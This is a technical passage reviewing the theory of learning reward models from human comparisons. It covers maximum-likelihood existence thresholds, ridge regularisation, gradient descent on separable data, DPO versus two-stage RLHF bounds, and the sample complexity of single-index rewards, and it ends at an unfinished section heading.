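Below the statistical threshold, many rewards fit an error-free labeller's choices, and finding one of them may be easier than finding the true one. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four heuristic algorithms that solve the binary problem outside a window from about α = 1.0 to 1.5. They find the teacher above the window, where it is the only solution left, and some rule that fits below it. At α = 1, a typical fitting rule puts about 31% of new pairs in the wrong order, compared with 23% for the Bayes-optimal student. Perfect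 agreement with the training comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a student has found the reward.

Much of the recent theory is about a version with no teacher, called the storage problem. The labels are coin flips, and the student looks for any vector of signs that agrees with all of them. Such vectors exist up to α ≈ 0.833, a value that physicists predicted with the replica method in 1989 and mathematicians have since confirmed. Fast algorithms have been proven to work only at much lower α. An algorithm from 1998 works below α = 0.005, and a later one works up to 0.1. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) reports that a 2026 algorithm by Jo and Lee works for every α below 0.327.

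These successes were puzzling because almost every solution of the storage problem is isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires changing a fixed fraction of the signs. An algorithm that improves its candidate step by step gets no sign that it is close to an isolated solution. Physicists suggested that fast algorithms instead find rare solutions that lie in large, connected clusters. Two papers from 2026 support this explanation:

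- Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, study algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly. They prove that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If it almost always finds some solution, the probability that the solution is isolated tends to zero. The result covers polynomials of any degree well below d/log d. The proof shows that after a small random change in the data, the number of solutions near an old isolated one is not reliably exactly one, so a stable output cannot keep pointing at a lone solution.
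- Li and Schoenbach study online algorithms, which see one feature's values across all comparisons, fix the sign of its weight for good, and move on. They prove that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with a probability that tends to zero, however long it computes. The signs already fixed allow at most one isolated solution, so the last few choices must all be exactly right.

These theorems explain which rules a fast algorithm can find when the labels are random. They don't settle whether a fast algorithm can find the teacher in the hard phase, between α = 1.249 and α = 1.493. The teacher is an isolated solution there, but it is also isolated above 1.493, where AMP finds it almost exactly. So isolation alone is not an obstacle when the labels carry information about the solution.

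*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) compares the teacher's version of the problem, in the regime where it is hard, to a one-way function in cryptography. Computing the labels from the weights is easy, but no known polynomial-time algorithm recovers weights that explain the labels. Cryptographers would want much stronger evidence than the failure of known algorithms before relying on this hardness.

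### Could lattice reduction break the barrier?

Lattice reduction shows that these predictions can be wrong. The Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász (LLL) algorithm finds short vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, and solves some problems on which low-degree polynomials and other standard methods fail. In one of Wein's examples, the task is to find a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of an N-dimensional space. Low-degree methods succeed only when d is much smaller than √N, whereas LLL succeeds for every d up to N − 1.

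If labellers could report exact score differences, LLL could also recover weights of +1 or −1 from a single comparison. The reported difference ⟨w, x⟩ would be a sum of known values with unknown signs. For 20 weights there are about a million possible sums, and a dozen or so decimal places are typically enough to tell them apart. LLL can find the right signs efficiently if the number has enough digits. The classical guarantee requires roughly d²/2 bits of precision for d weights, which is 50 million bits for 10,000 weights.

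A comparison gives only the sign of the score difference, so 13,500 comparisons in the hard phase supply at most 13,500 bits. Each comparison gives an inequality, but the standard lattice attack requires a precise equation, so it does not apply even when the labeller makes no mistakes. Noise is a second obstacle, because LLL tolerates very little of it.

Neither point proves that every algebraic method fails on one-bit answers. The example with the clearest hard phase has no noise, and Wein advises the most caution about noiseless problems. A safer version of the conjecture would flip a small fraction of the picks at random, since these flips usually break brittle algebraic methods but leave the hard phase in place. Wein also cites evidence that a related problem is hard. A 2025 reduction shows that an efficient algorithm for a symmetric version of the storage problem would also solve lattice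 problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. No comparable reduction appears to exist for recovering a teacher from ordinary comparisons.

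## How close does the standard maximum-likelihood fit come?

Developers rarely train reward models with AMP. They use the maximum-likelihood fit, which minimises the sum over all comparisons of

ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y⟨w, x⟩.

The margin m is the reward of the answer the labeller picked minus the reward of the other answer, under the weights w. Each term of the loss is convex in m, and m is linear in w, so the total loss is convex and has no false minima. Standard methods such as gradient descent can therefore bring it arbitrarily close to its lowest value. The hard phase of the previous section doesn't arise, because the weights here aren't restricted to +1 or −1. That leaves the statistical questions of whether a best-fitting reward exists and how close it is to the true one.

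### When some reward agrees with every pick

If some w gives a positive margin on every comparison, statisticians call the data separable. Doubling w then doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. The loss falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it, so the likelihood has no finite maximiser. If every direction for w gives at least one comparison a negative margin, moving far enough in any direction raises the loss, and a finite best fit exists.

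In the simplest case, the picks are coin flips that don't depend on the answers. For this case, Cover used a counting argument in the 1960s to find how many comparisons it takes to rule out separability.

Each comparison cuts the space of weight vectors along a plane through the origin. On one side A scores higher, on the other B does. Let R(n, d) be the number of regions that n such planes create in d dimensions. All weight vectors in a region produce the same n picks, so R(n, d) is also the number of pick patterns that linear rewards can produce. The n old planes cut a new plane into R(n, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. Therefore

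R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1).

One plane creates two regions, and in one dimension there are never more than two. Starting from these values, the recursion gives

R(n, d) = 2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. With two features and three comparisons, for example, linear rewards can produce six of the eight possible patterns.

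If each pick is a fair coin flip, all 2ⁿ patterns of picks are equally likely, so the data are separable with probability R(n, d)/2ⁿ. This equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so the probability is exactly one half by symmetry. For large d, the probability drops sharply near n = 2d. With 4,096 features, the probability that some reward agrees with every pick falls from 98% at 8,010 comparisons to 2% at 8,380.

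### Informative picks move the boundary

Picks that depend on the true reward are easier to fit, because the true reward already agrees with most of them. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, located the boundary for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Their version without an intercept matches comparisons. A finite fit exists, with probability tending to one, if d/n is below

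h(γ) = minimum over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²],

and fails to exist, with probability tending to one, if d/n is above it. Here γ is the standard deviation of the true score differences, Z is a standard Gaussian variable, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. V is the true margin of a random comparison divided by γ, so it is positive when the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer.

The formula comes from geometry in n dimensions, with one coordinate per comparison. The data are separable if the subspace spanned by the uninformative features meets a certain cone. When n is large, a random subspace almost always meets a cone if their dimensions add up to more than n, and almost never does if they add up to less.

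At γ = 0 the minimum is 1/2, which corresponds to Cover's threshold of n = 2d. For an error-free labeller, V is always positive, so the expectation falls to zero as t goes to minus infinity, and no number of comparisons per feature gives a finite fit. Evaluating the formula numerically for Bradley-Terry labellers gives the values between these extremes.

| Standard deviation of score differences, γ | Picks that contradict the true reward | Comparisons per feature needed for a finite fit | Comparisons needed with 4,096 features |
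|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.28 | 9,300 |
| 2.24 | 21% | 3.07 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 11% | 5.4 | 22,100 |
| error-free labeller | 0% | no number suffices | no number suffices |

In the second row, with 4,096 features and 9,000 comparisons, about 3,000 of the labeller's picks go against their own values, yet some linear reward function still reproduces all 9,000 picks.

Correlations between features don't move the boundary at a given γ, because a linear change of coordinates removes them without changing whether some reward agrees with every pick. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of yes-or-no outcomes and to elliptical features, a family that includes the Gaussian. The predicted curve describes the infinite limit, but Candès and Sur found that simulations with 4,000 observations matched it closely.

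Pukdee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to 10,000 comparisons, or about 2.4 per feature. For Gaussian features, that would be just enough for a finite fit at γ = 1 and too few at γ = 2.24. A language model's hidden states aren't Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that fits of this size can lie close to the boundary.

### Too large and too noisy

In the classical regime, the maximum-likelihood estimate is nearly unbiased, and its variance is the inverse Fisher information. Sur and Candès (2018) show in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that neither property holds when n and d grow together, even with five or ten observations per feature.

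Their main example has 4,000 observations, 800 independent Gaussian features and γ² = 5, so α = 5 is well above the boundary of 3.07. The fitted weights scatter around 1.499 times the true ones. Across 10,000 simulated datasets, the fitted values of weights whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, whereas the classical formula predicts 2.66. In the same units, the true weights have a root-mean-square size of 5. Doubling the number of observations per feature to ten reduces the inflation factor from 1.499 to 1.17.

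Three equations in three unknowns predict these numbers. The equations depend on the true weights only through γ and on the size of the dataset only through α. Sur and Candès derive them by building an approximate message passing algorithm that tracks the maximum-likelihood fit. The prediction of 1.499 also held when they replaced the Gaussian features with standardised genetic markers that take only three values.

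Inflating every weight by the same factor doesn't change the order of any two answers, so it does no harm to a system that only picks the highest-scoring one. Solving the equations for the main example gives an overlap of 0.845 between the fitted and true weights, which means that noise causes the fit to put 18% of new pairs in the wrong order. The replica formula gives about 17% for the Bayes-optimal student with Gaussian weights and the same γ and α. By this measure the plain fit comes close to the best possible, even though its weights are 50% too large.

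The probabilities are affected more. When the fitted reward gives A a three-point lead on a new pair, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 95% chance that the labeller picks A. But the true lead on such pairs averages only 1.4 points, and the labeller picks A about 76% of the time. Dividing the weights by 1.5 removes the average inflation, but the predicted chance is still too high, at 88%, because a large fitted lead is partly due to noise that favours A. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression remains over-confident when data are plentiful, by an amount of order d/n.

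Scale also matters when a developer trades the reward off against something else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. If the training reaches the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to

(original probability) · exp(reward/β).

A reward that is 1.5 times too large therefore has the same effect as cutting β by a third, and the trained model moves further from the original than the developer intended. A developer who tunes β by inspecting the resulting model will partly compensate for this without knowing the cause.

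Correcting the inflation requires γ, which can't be observed directly. Sur and Candès estimate it by refitting the model on smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until no finite fit exists. The ratio of features to observations at that boundary corresponds to one value of γ, and their equations then give the inflation factor. The correction is unavailable when the full dataset is separable.

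### A penalty restores the finite fit

Ridge regularisation adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A finite minimum then exists for every dataset. At w = 0 every comparison contributes ln 2, so the total is n ln 2. The minimiser ŵ can't do worse than that, and its penalty alone must therefore satisfy

‖ŵ‖² ≤ 2n ln 2 / λ.

The penalty also makes the loss strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. This minimiser is the most probable w given the data under a Gaussian prior, which suggests ridge should do well when the true weights are Gaussian.

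Aubin and colleagues compared ridge-penalised logistic regression with the Bayes-optimal estimator for an error-free labeller, the case in which the unpenalised fit never exists. With λ tuned at each α, the regression's error exceeded the Bayes-optimal error by about 0.00001. They proved the formula behind this comparison and evaluated it numerically. The best λ shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, and if λ is kept fixed, the error no longer falls at the optimal 1/α rate.

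The choice of loss matters more than small errors in λ. The next table compares several fits for an error-free labeller.

| Method | Error on new comparisons for large α | At α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.4417/α | 0.44% |
| Logistic loss, tuned ridge | nearly the same | 0.44% |
| Largest margin (logistic loss as λ → 0) | 0.500/α | 0.50% |
| Square loss, any fixed ridge | 0.2405/√α | 2.4% |
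| Adding up labelled vectors | 0.399/√α | 4.0% |

The square loss treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to match, so it penalises a reward function for scoring the right answer far above the wrong one. Without a regularisation penalty, its error also rises to 50%, no better than guessing, at one comparison per feature, then falls again with more comparisons.

Aubin and colleagues also construct a loss and penalty that provably reach the Bayes-optimal error. This requires knowing the distribution of the true weights and the labeller's noise model, and the resulting objective isn't convex. For Gaussian weights, it could lower the error of tuned logistic regression by only the remaining 0.00001.

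Ridge is much further from optimal when each true weight is +1 or −1 than when the weights are Gaussian. Rotation changes neither the distribution of Gaussian difference vectors nor the ridge penalty, so the fit does equally well for any true w of a given length. At α = 1.6 it puts about 20% of new pairs in the wrong order, as it does for Gaussian weights, while AMP, which uses the fact that the weights are ±1, recovers every weight.

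A penalty chosen for good ordering may not give good probabilities. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studies this for a labeller with Gaussian noise. It derives the joint distribution of three probabilities for the same new input: the true one, the Bayes-optimal one and the one from ridge-penalised logistic regression. The Bayes-optimal probabilities are calibrated, so outcomes given a probability of 80% occur 80% of the time. Logistic regression can be over- or under-confident depending on λ, and a suitable λ reduces over-confidence. The paper compares tuning λ by the logistic loss with tuning it by the number of wrong predictions. The number of wrong predictions doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, so a developer who needs probabilities has reason to prefer the logistic loss on held-out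 comparisons.

*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies a different penalty, based on the Jeffreys prior, which depends on the Fisher information and needs no λ.

### What gradient descent does with separable data

On separable data, gradient descent without a penalty never reaches a minimum. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Once all margins are large, each term of the loss is close to exp(−m), so the comparison with the smallest margin dominates the total. The loss then falls fastest when w turns to raise that margin. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin. Aubin and colleagues cite an earlier result that, as λ goes to zero, the ridge-penalised fit approaches the same direction.

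This can produce surprising weights. Suppose there are two comparisons. In the first, the winner has four more correct facts and the same politeness. In the second, the winner has one more point of politeness and the same number of correct facts. The winner-minus-loser vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (4, 1), which gives facts four times the weight of politeness. The largest-margin direction makes the two margins equal, so it gives politeness four times the weight of facts.

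Convergence is slow. In this example, gradient descent from zero gives politeness 2.9 times the weight of facts when the number of steps times the step size reaches 1,000. Training a thousand times as long raises the ratio to 3.3. The length of w grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. A reward model trained for a limited time on separable data therefore has a finite scale that depends on when training stops. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, and training for one or two passes over the data has this effect whether or not developers intend it.

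For an error-free labeller, the largest-margin reward is nearly as good as the Bayes-optimal one. With a noisy labeller, it must also match every mistaken pick, and the mistaken picks with the smallest margins help determine its direction. This is a reason to stop early or use a penalty, even when the optimiser could match every label.

### The same loss in direct preference optimization

DPO applies the same loss to β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. If the policy (the trained model's distribution over answers) is log-linear in known features, fitting it is again a logistic regression, and the original model determines a known offset for each pair. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in its analysis.

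The offset is finite, so it can't stop the weights from growing when some direction agrees with every pick. The condition for a finite fit is therefore the same as for a reward model with the same features. Below the boundary, DPO without a stopping rule raises the probability of each winner relative to the loser without limit. A larger β doesn't prevent this, although β is supposed to keep the model close to the original. In the two-stage method, a developer can first fit a finite reward with a ridge penalty, and β then limits how far the policy moves.

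With enough data and a sufficiently flexible policy, the two methods agree. If they use the same linear features and β, and the policy can represent the exact optimum, they solve the same logistic regression and produce the same policy. Any statistical difference must come from differences in what the reward model and the policy can represent, or in how easily each can be learned.

### Does DPO need more comparisons?

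Nika and colleagues take a true reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy that is log-linear in d_P features, and they assume that both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. Apart from a cost that comes from the penalty itself, their bounds on the loss in expected reward are of order

√(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

At a fixed β, DPO has a smaller bound than the two-stage method when there are many comparisons, but a larger one when there are few. However, a fixed β leaves an error that more data can't remove, and β can't be zero in DPO because the bound would become infinite. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a bound of the same order. How the two methods' bounds compare then depends only on how many features the reward and the policy each need. If the reward needs a tenth as many as the policy, the two-stage method's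 bound is about three times smaller than DPO's.

When the features coincide, the two methods can produce identical policies, so a difference in their bounds must then come from the analysis. The different powers of n therefore don't by themselves show that one method uses data better. One analysis uses the fact that an error in the reward leads to a loss of at most the same order, which gives the square root. The other uses the fact that the loss is proportional to the squared error near the optimum of the penalised objective, which gives 1/n. The remaining argument for a difference between the methods concerns the dimensions d_R and d_P. Nika and colleagues expect the gap between them to be larger in problems with a sequence of decisions, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

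The analysis also covers true rewards that aren't linear. If the best linear approximation is off by up to ε, the two-stage bound contains an extra 2ε term that doesn't shrink with more data. DPO can avoid this term if the log-linear policies include a suitable optimum and β shrinks with n.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) find a difference even when the reward and policy have the same number of features and both can represent the truth. They consider answers made of two tokens, the pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. The first token's reward depends on only k of its d features, and the second token's reward depends on a single feature of the pair.

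A reward model has to learn those k weights. A policy chooses the first token before the second, so it must also account for what is likely to follow. Suppose a first token has no reward of its own but leads, with equal probability under the original model, to a second token worth 2 points or one worth 0. With β = 1, the policy must treat the first token as worth ln(½e² + ½) ≈ 1.43 points. These continuation values depend on the original model and can involve all d features, even though the reward involves only k. The two-stage method also requires these values, but it can compute them by generating answers during reinforcement learning, without input from labellers.

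Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their true values. They prove that, for reward learning, an estimator given the sparsity has a squared error in the estimated score differences of at most order k log d / n. For DPO, every estimator has an error of at least order d/n on this problem. Ignoring constants, the reduction in error is the same as in the earlier sparse example, about tenfold for 50 relevant features out of 4,096.

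The theorem doesn't show that a computationally efficient reward learner beats DPO. The d/n lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. The estimator that achieves k log d / n searches over sets of features, which is infeasible at this size. The efficient ℓ1 estimator is guaranteed only a rate of √(k log d / n), which is larger than d/n once n reaches d². Under the restricted eigenvalue condition from the sparse-preference work, the ℓ1 estimator would have the faster rate and an advantage over DPO. The proof also doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the same mechanism to operate there.

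The prediction was tested on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a publicly available safety dataset and three random seeds. As the data became scarcer, a separately trained reward model outperformed the reward implied by DPO at judging both which answer was better and which was safer. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment didn't control how sparse the reward was, so other differences between the two kinds of training could explain the result.

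With unlimited data, whether the two-stage method or DPO does better depends on which model is too simple. Shi and colleagues prove that the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy. If only the reward model is too simple, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. If both models are too simple and can represent exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well.

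*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of the first case. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the original model chooses each with equal probability. The policy has one adjustable number θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Almost all comparisons are between the first and third answers. DPO matches the one-point gap between them, which for β = 1 requires θ ≈ 1. This also lowers the probability of the best answer from 33% to 9% and the expected reward from 2 to about 1.85. A separate reward model with one score per answer would learn all three scores from the same unlimited data, and reinforcement learning would then make θ negative.

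The failure depends on which pairs the labellers saw. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the reward its policy can express that best matches the choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Their modified method, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can fit the comparisons without distorting the policy. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences more often than DPO.

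## What changes when the reward is nonlinear and its features must be learned?

The results so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A neural reward model changes its features during training, and the true reward may rise and then fall along any one of them, as when people prefer an answer of moderate length to a very short or very long one. The simplest model with both complications is the single-index reward

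r(x) = s(θ·x).

Here x is a list of d numbers describing a prompt and an answer, θ is an unknown vector of length one, and s is a fixed function called the link. Theorists usually take the entries of x to be independent standard Gaussians, which makes z = θ·x a standard Gaussian too. The student has to find θ, the only direction in x that affects the reward.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) show in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that an exhaustive search can find the direction, which has d unknowns, from on the order of d numerical ratings. The number of ratings a fast method needs depends on the shape of the link.

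### Hermite coefficients and the two exponents

At the start of training the student's direction w is random, and its overlap ρ with θ is about 1/√d, or 1/64 for 4,096 features. To improve, the student must detect from the data which way to turn w. The Hermite polynomials measure how strong that signal is. The first four are

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The k-th Hermite coefficient of s is the average of s(z)·He_k(z) over a standard Gaussian z. If the student correlates the ratings with He_k(w·x), it gets this coefficient times ρᵏ, up to a constant. At the start, a first-order signal is therefore about 1/64 and a third-order signal is about 1/262,000.

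The **information exponent** ℓ is the smallest k ≥ 1 whose Hermite coefficient is not zero. It is 1 for a linear reward and 3 for s = He₃, because different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated. Online gradient descent, which uses each rating only once, needs on the order of d^(ℓ−1) ratings when ℓ ≥ 2, up to logarithms. Correlational queries are averages of the rating multiplied by a function of x, and the gradient of the squared error uses only these. Methods restricted to such queries need on the order of d^(ℓ/2) ratings, or d if that is larger.

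A student can avoid these limits by transforming the ratings first. If the reward is He₃(θ·x) and the ratings are exact, the average of z·r is zero, but the average of z·r³ is 324, so cubing the ratings lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The **generative exponent** k* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the ratings can produce. Damian and colleagues prove that polynomial-time statistical-query methods need at least order d^(k*/2) ratings, with a matching result for low-degree polynomials. Their algorithm succeeds with order max(d, d^(k*/2)) ratings. For k* = 4, it transforms the ratings, combines them into a d × d matrix and takes the leading eigenvector as a rough estimate of θ. It then refines that estimate in about log d rounds on fresh data.

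The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Exhaustive search needs order d in every row.

| Link s(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online gradient descent | Best correlational method | Best statistical-query method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | d | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^1.5 | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d |
| z²·e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

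In the last row, fast methods need more ratings than exhaustive search by a factor of d. For 4,096 features, that means millions of ratings rather than thousands.

Such links may be rare. Every polynomial link has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and 2 only if it is even, meaning s(z) = s(−z). Damian and colleagues do construct smooth links for every exponent. But Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that exponents above 2 usually depend on exact cancellations, which a small change in the link destroys. Parities, discussed below, are the main exception.

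### From learned features to a policy

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to reward models. The labeller gives each answer a numerical rating, y = r(x) + noise, rather than comparing two answers. The noise is uniform between −τ and τ, and the link is a polynomial with a finite maximum. The student is a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, each with its own direction w_j, trained in two stages.

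In the first stage only the directions change, one new rating at a time. Each example's squared error has the weight e^(y/β₁), where β₁ is a temperature. A low temperature concentrates training on highly rated answers, which the final policy will also favour. Near the start of training, the useful part of each update is proportional to

y·e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The weighting therefore transforms the rating into a function that contains all powers of the rating. Let I be the lowest power of the link whose information exponent equals k*. Higuchi and colleagues show that the weighted ratings carry no signal of order below k*, and that the signal of order k* has strength of about 1/β₁^(I−1) when β₁ is large.

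For example, the reward s = −He₄ peaks at z = ±√3. Its information exponent is 4, but its square has a nonzero second-order coefficient, so k* = 2 and I = 2.

Their recovery theorem holds for any fixed β₁ above a constant that doesn't depend on d. With high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons find θ. Up to logarithms, the number of steps is

- β₁^(2(I−1)) · d^max(k*−1, 1) to reach an overlap of at least 1 over a power of log d, which they call weak recovery, and
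- a further β₁^(2(I−1)) · d/ε² to reach an overlap of 1 − ε.

Each step uses one new rating, so these step counts are also sample sizes. Since a polynomial link has k* ≤ 2, both are proportional to d. In the example, the dependence on d falls from d³ for unweighted online gradient descent to d, with an extra factor of β₁². The theorem requires the neurons' activation function to have a matching non-zero Hermite coefficient. Its analysis covers only the leading part of the gradient, which dominates while the network's output is small.

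The constant threshold for β₁ improves on earlier work, which needed a temperature that grows with a power of log d. Such a high temperature makes the weights almost equal, which removes most of the benefit. But if β₁ is too low, a few misleading high ratings dominate the updates before the network has found the right feature.

In the second stage, the directions stay fixed, and weighted ridge regression fits the network's output weights to T new ratings. The fitted reward then determines the policy through the exponential formula of the previous section, with a second temperature, β₂, replacing β. β₂ can be lower than β₁ because the features have already been learned.

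Higuchi and colleagues judge the result by a value gap, the expected true reward of an ideal policy at a target temperature β* minus that of the learned policy. For technical reasons they confine the learned policy to a bounded region of the relevant directions. The gap then has three parts:

- **Temperature mismatch.** For a link with ordinary quadratic peaks, this is at most about half of |β* − β₂| at low temperatures.
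- **Confinement.** This is at most proportional to β₂.
- **Learning error.** For quadratic peaks and weights e^(y/β₂), this is at most proportional to D · [β₂^(−1.75) · (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) · T^(−1/4)].

The factor D measures how well the weighted training data cover the policies that lie between the ideal one and the learned one. Even if D stays the same, halving β₂ multiplies the last term by 2.6. Because that term falls only as the fourth root of T, offsetting the increase takes 45 times as many ratings.

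A developer might instead compute the weights from a preliminary reward model, frozen before the second stage. The powers of β₂ in the two learning terms then become −1 − m/2 and −1 − m/4, where m is the number of dimensions spanned by θ and the neurons' directions. With m = 10, offsetting a halved β₂ takes about 16,000 times as many ratings, though the number actually needed may be much lower because these terms are upper bounds. The paper suggests considering only temperatures at which the learning bound is acceptably small, and choosing from these the one with the smallest loss from the other two parts.

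### What a comparison does to the exponent

The weights that Higuchi and colleagues use require numerical ratings. No published analysis seems to cover comparisons of single-index rewards, so the following result comes from a direct calculation rather than a theorem in the literature.

A comparison gives y = +1 or −1. Any function of y can therefore be written as a + by, so transforming y, for example by cubing it, doesn't help the learner. *The Polynomial Method is Universal for Distribution-Free Correlational SQ Learning* (2020) states the general result that, for yes-or-no labels and a known input distribution, correlational queries are as powerful as any statistical queries.

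The Bradley-Terry curve, however, is already nonlinear. Let u and v be the projections of answers A and B on θ, and let c set the scale of the reward. The expected answer is

E[y | u, v] = tanh(c·(s(u) − s(v))/2) ≈ c·(s(u) − s(v))/2 − c³·(s(u) − s(v))³/24.

For s = He₃, the linear term is uncorrelated with u. In the cubic term, the parts of u·(s(u) − s(v))³ that contain s(v) average to zero, and the remaining part, u·s(u)³, averages 324. The first Hermite coefficient of the expected answer is therefore about −324c³/24 = −13.5c³. Because this coefficient is nonzero, the exponent drops from 3 to 1 without any action by the student.

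This approximation holds only when c is very small. For a Bradley-Terry labeller whose score differences have a standard deviation of one (c ≈ 0.29), numerical integration gives a coefficient of −0.046. For an error-free labeller, the coefficient is −0.24. The adding-up rule from the first section therefore works even for this reward, but the sum points towards −θ, so the student has to reverse it.

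| Labeller | Comparisons per feature for an overlap of 0.5, s = He₃ | The same for a linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, standard deviation of one | 80 | 2 |

An exponent of 1 can thus come with a large constant. For small c, the number of comparisons grows as 1/c⁶, so halving the scale of the reward multiplies the number of comparisons by 64. The information in each comparison falls only as c², which would account for a factor of about four.

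Comparisons can't make every link easy to learn. Damian and colleagues prove that processing a label, whether randomly or deterministically, can't lower its generative exponent. A labeller's pick is a random function of the two exact scores, so by the same argument the link z²·e^(−z²) still has an exponent of at least 4 under comparisons. Damian and colleagues also cite a yes-or-no label, with carefully chosen constants, whose exponent is 4.

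### Even rewards have a threshold

If the link is even, as in r(x) = (θ·x)², then θ and −θ produce the same reward and no first-order signal exists. The student must rely on a second-order signal, and weak recovery becomes possible only above a positive sample ratio α. For ratings y, Defilippis and colleagues quote a proven formula for the value α_c at which AMP, the fast algorithm of the earlier sections, first does better than guessing:

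1/α_c = average over y of (E[z² − 1 | y])².

An exact rating of (θ·x)² reveals z², so the right-hand side is the average of (z² − 1)², which is 2. AMP therefore needs half a rating per feature. Recovering θ from such ratings is called phase retrieval, because imaging devices often record the strength of a wave but not its phase.

As with the similar-or-different question earlier, AMP needs to start with nonzero overlap, which here comes from a random starting guess. The number of rounds it needs then grows with d, but state evolution covers only a number of rounds that stays fixed as d grows. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) extends the analysis to this case and proves sharp thresholds for both weak and strong recovery. The proof requires Gaussian data, but simulations with entries of +1 and −1 show the same thresholds.

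For comparisons, the threshold again has to be calculated directly. An error-free labeller prefers A when (θ·x_A)² exceeds (θ·x_B)². The difference of the squares factorises:

(θ·x_A)² − (θ·x_B)² = [θ·(x_A − x_B)] · [θ·(x_A + x_B)].

So the labeller picks A exactly when the two brackets have the same sign. Adding up the labelled difference vectors gives no information about θ here. A matrix version of the rule can work. It adds xxᵀ for each winner, subtracts it for each loser, and takes the leading eigenvector of the result.

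Solving AMP's equations near zero overlap gives a threshold of π²/8 ≈ 1.23 comparisons per feature for the error-free labeller. For a Bradley-Terry labeller whose score differences have a standard deviation of one, the threshold is about 4.1. With 4,096 features, AMP starts to learn after about 2,050 exact ratings, 5,050 error-free comparisons or 17,000 noisy ones, whereas a linear reward has no such threshold.

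Noise raises AMP's threshold far more for some even links than for others. Defilippis and colleagues study ratings of the form y = √λ·s(z) + Gaussian noise and define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the lowest power for which the average of s(z)^β·(z² − 1) is not zero. As λ goes to zero, the statistical threshold grows as 1/λ but AMP's grows as 1/λ^β. The exponent is 1 for z² and 2 for He₄, and never exceeds 2 for polynomials of degree below 20. When β = 2, lowering λ a hundredfold multiplies the statistical threshold by about 100 and AMP's by about 10,000.

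Comparisons make this worse because the expansion of tanh has only odd powers, so learning from them can't use the square of He₄ and has to rely on its cube. For small c, AMP's threshold then grows as 1/c⁶ for comparisons and as 1/c⁴ for ratings with λ = c². The statistical threshold grows as 1/c² for both.

### Rewards with several hidden directions

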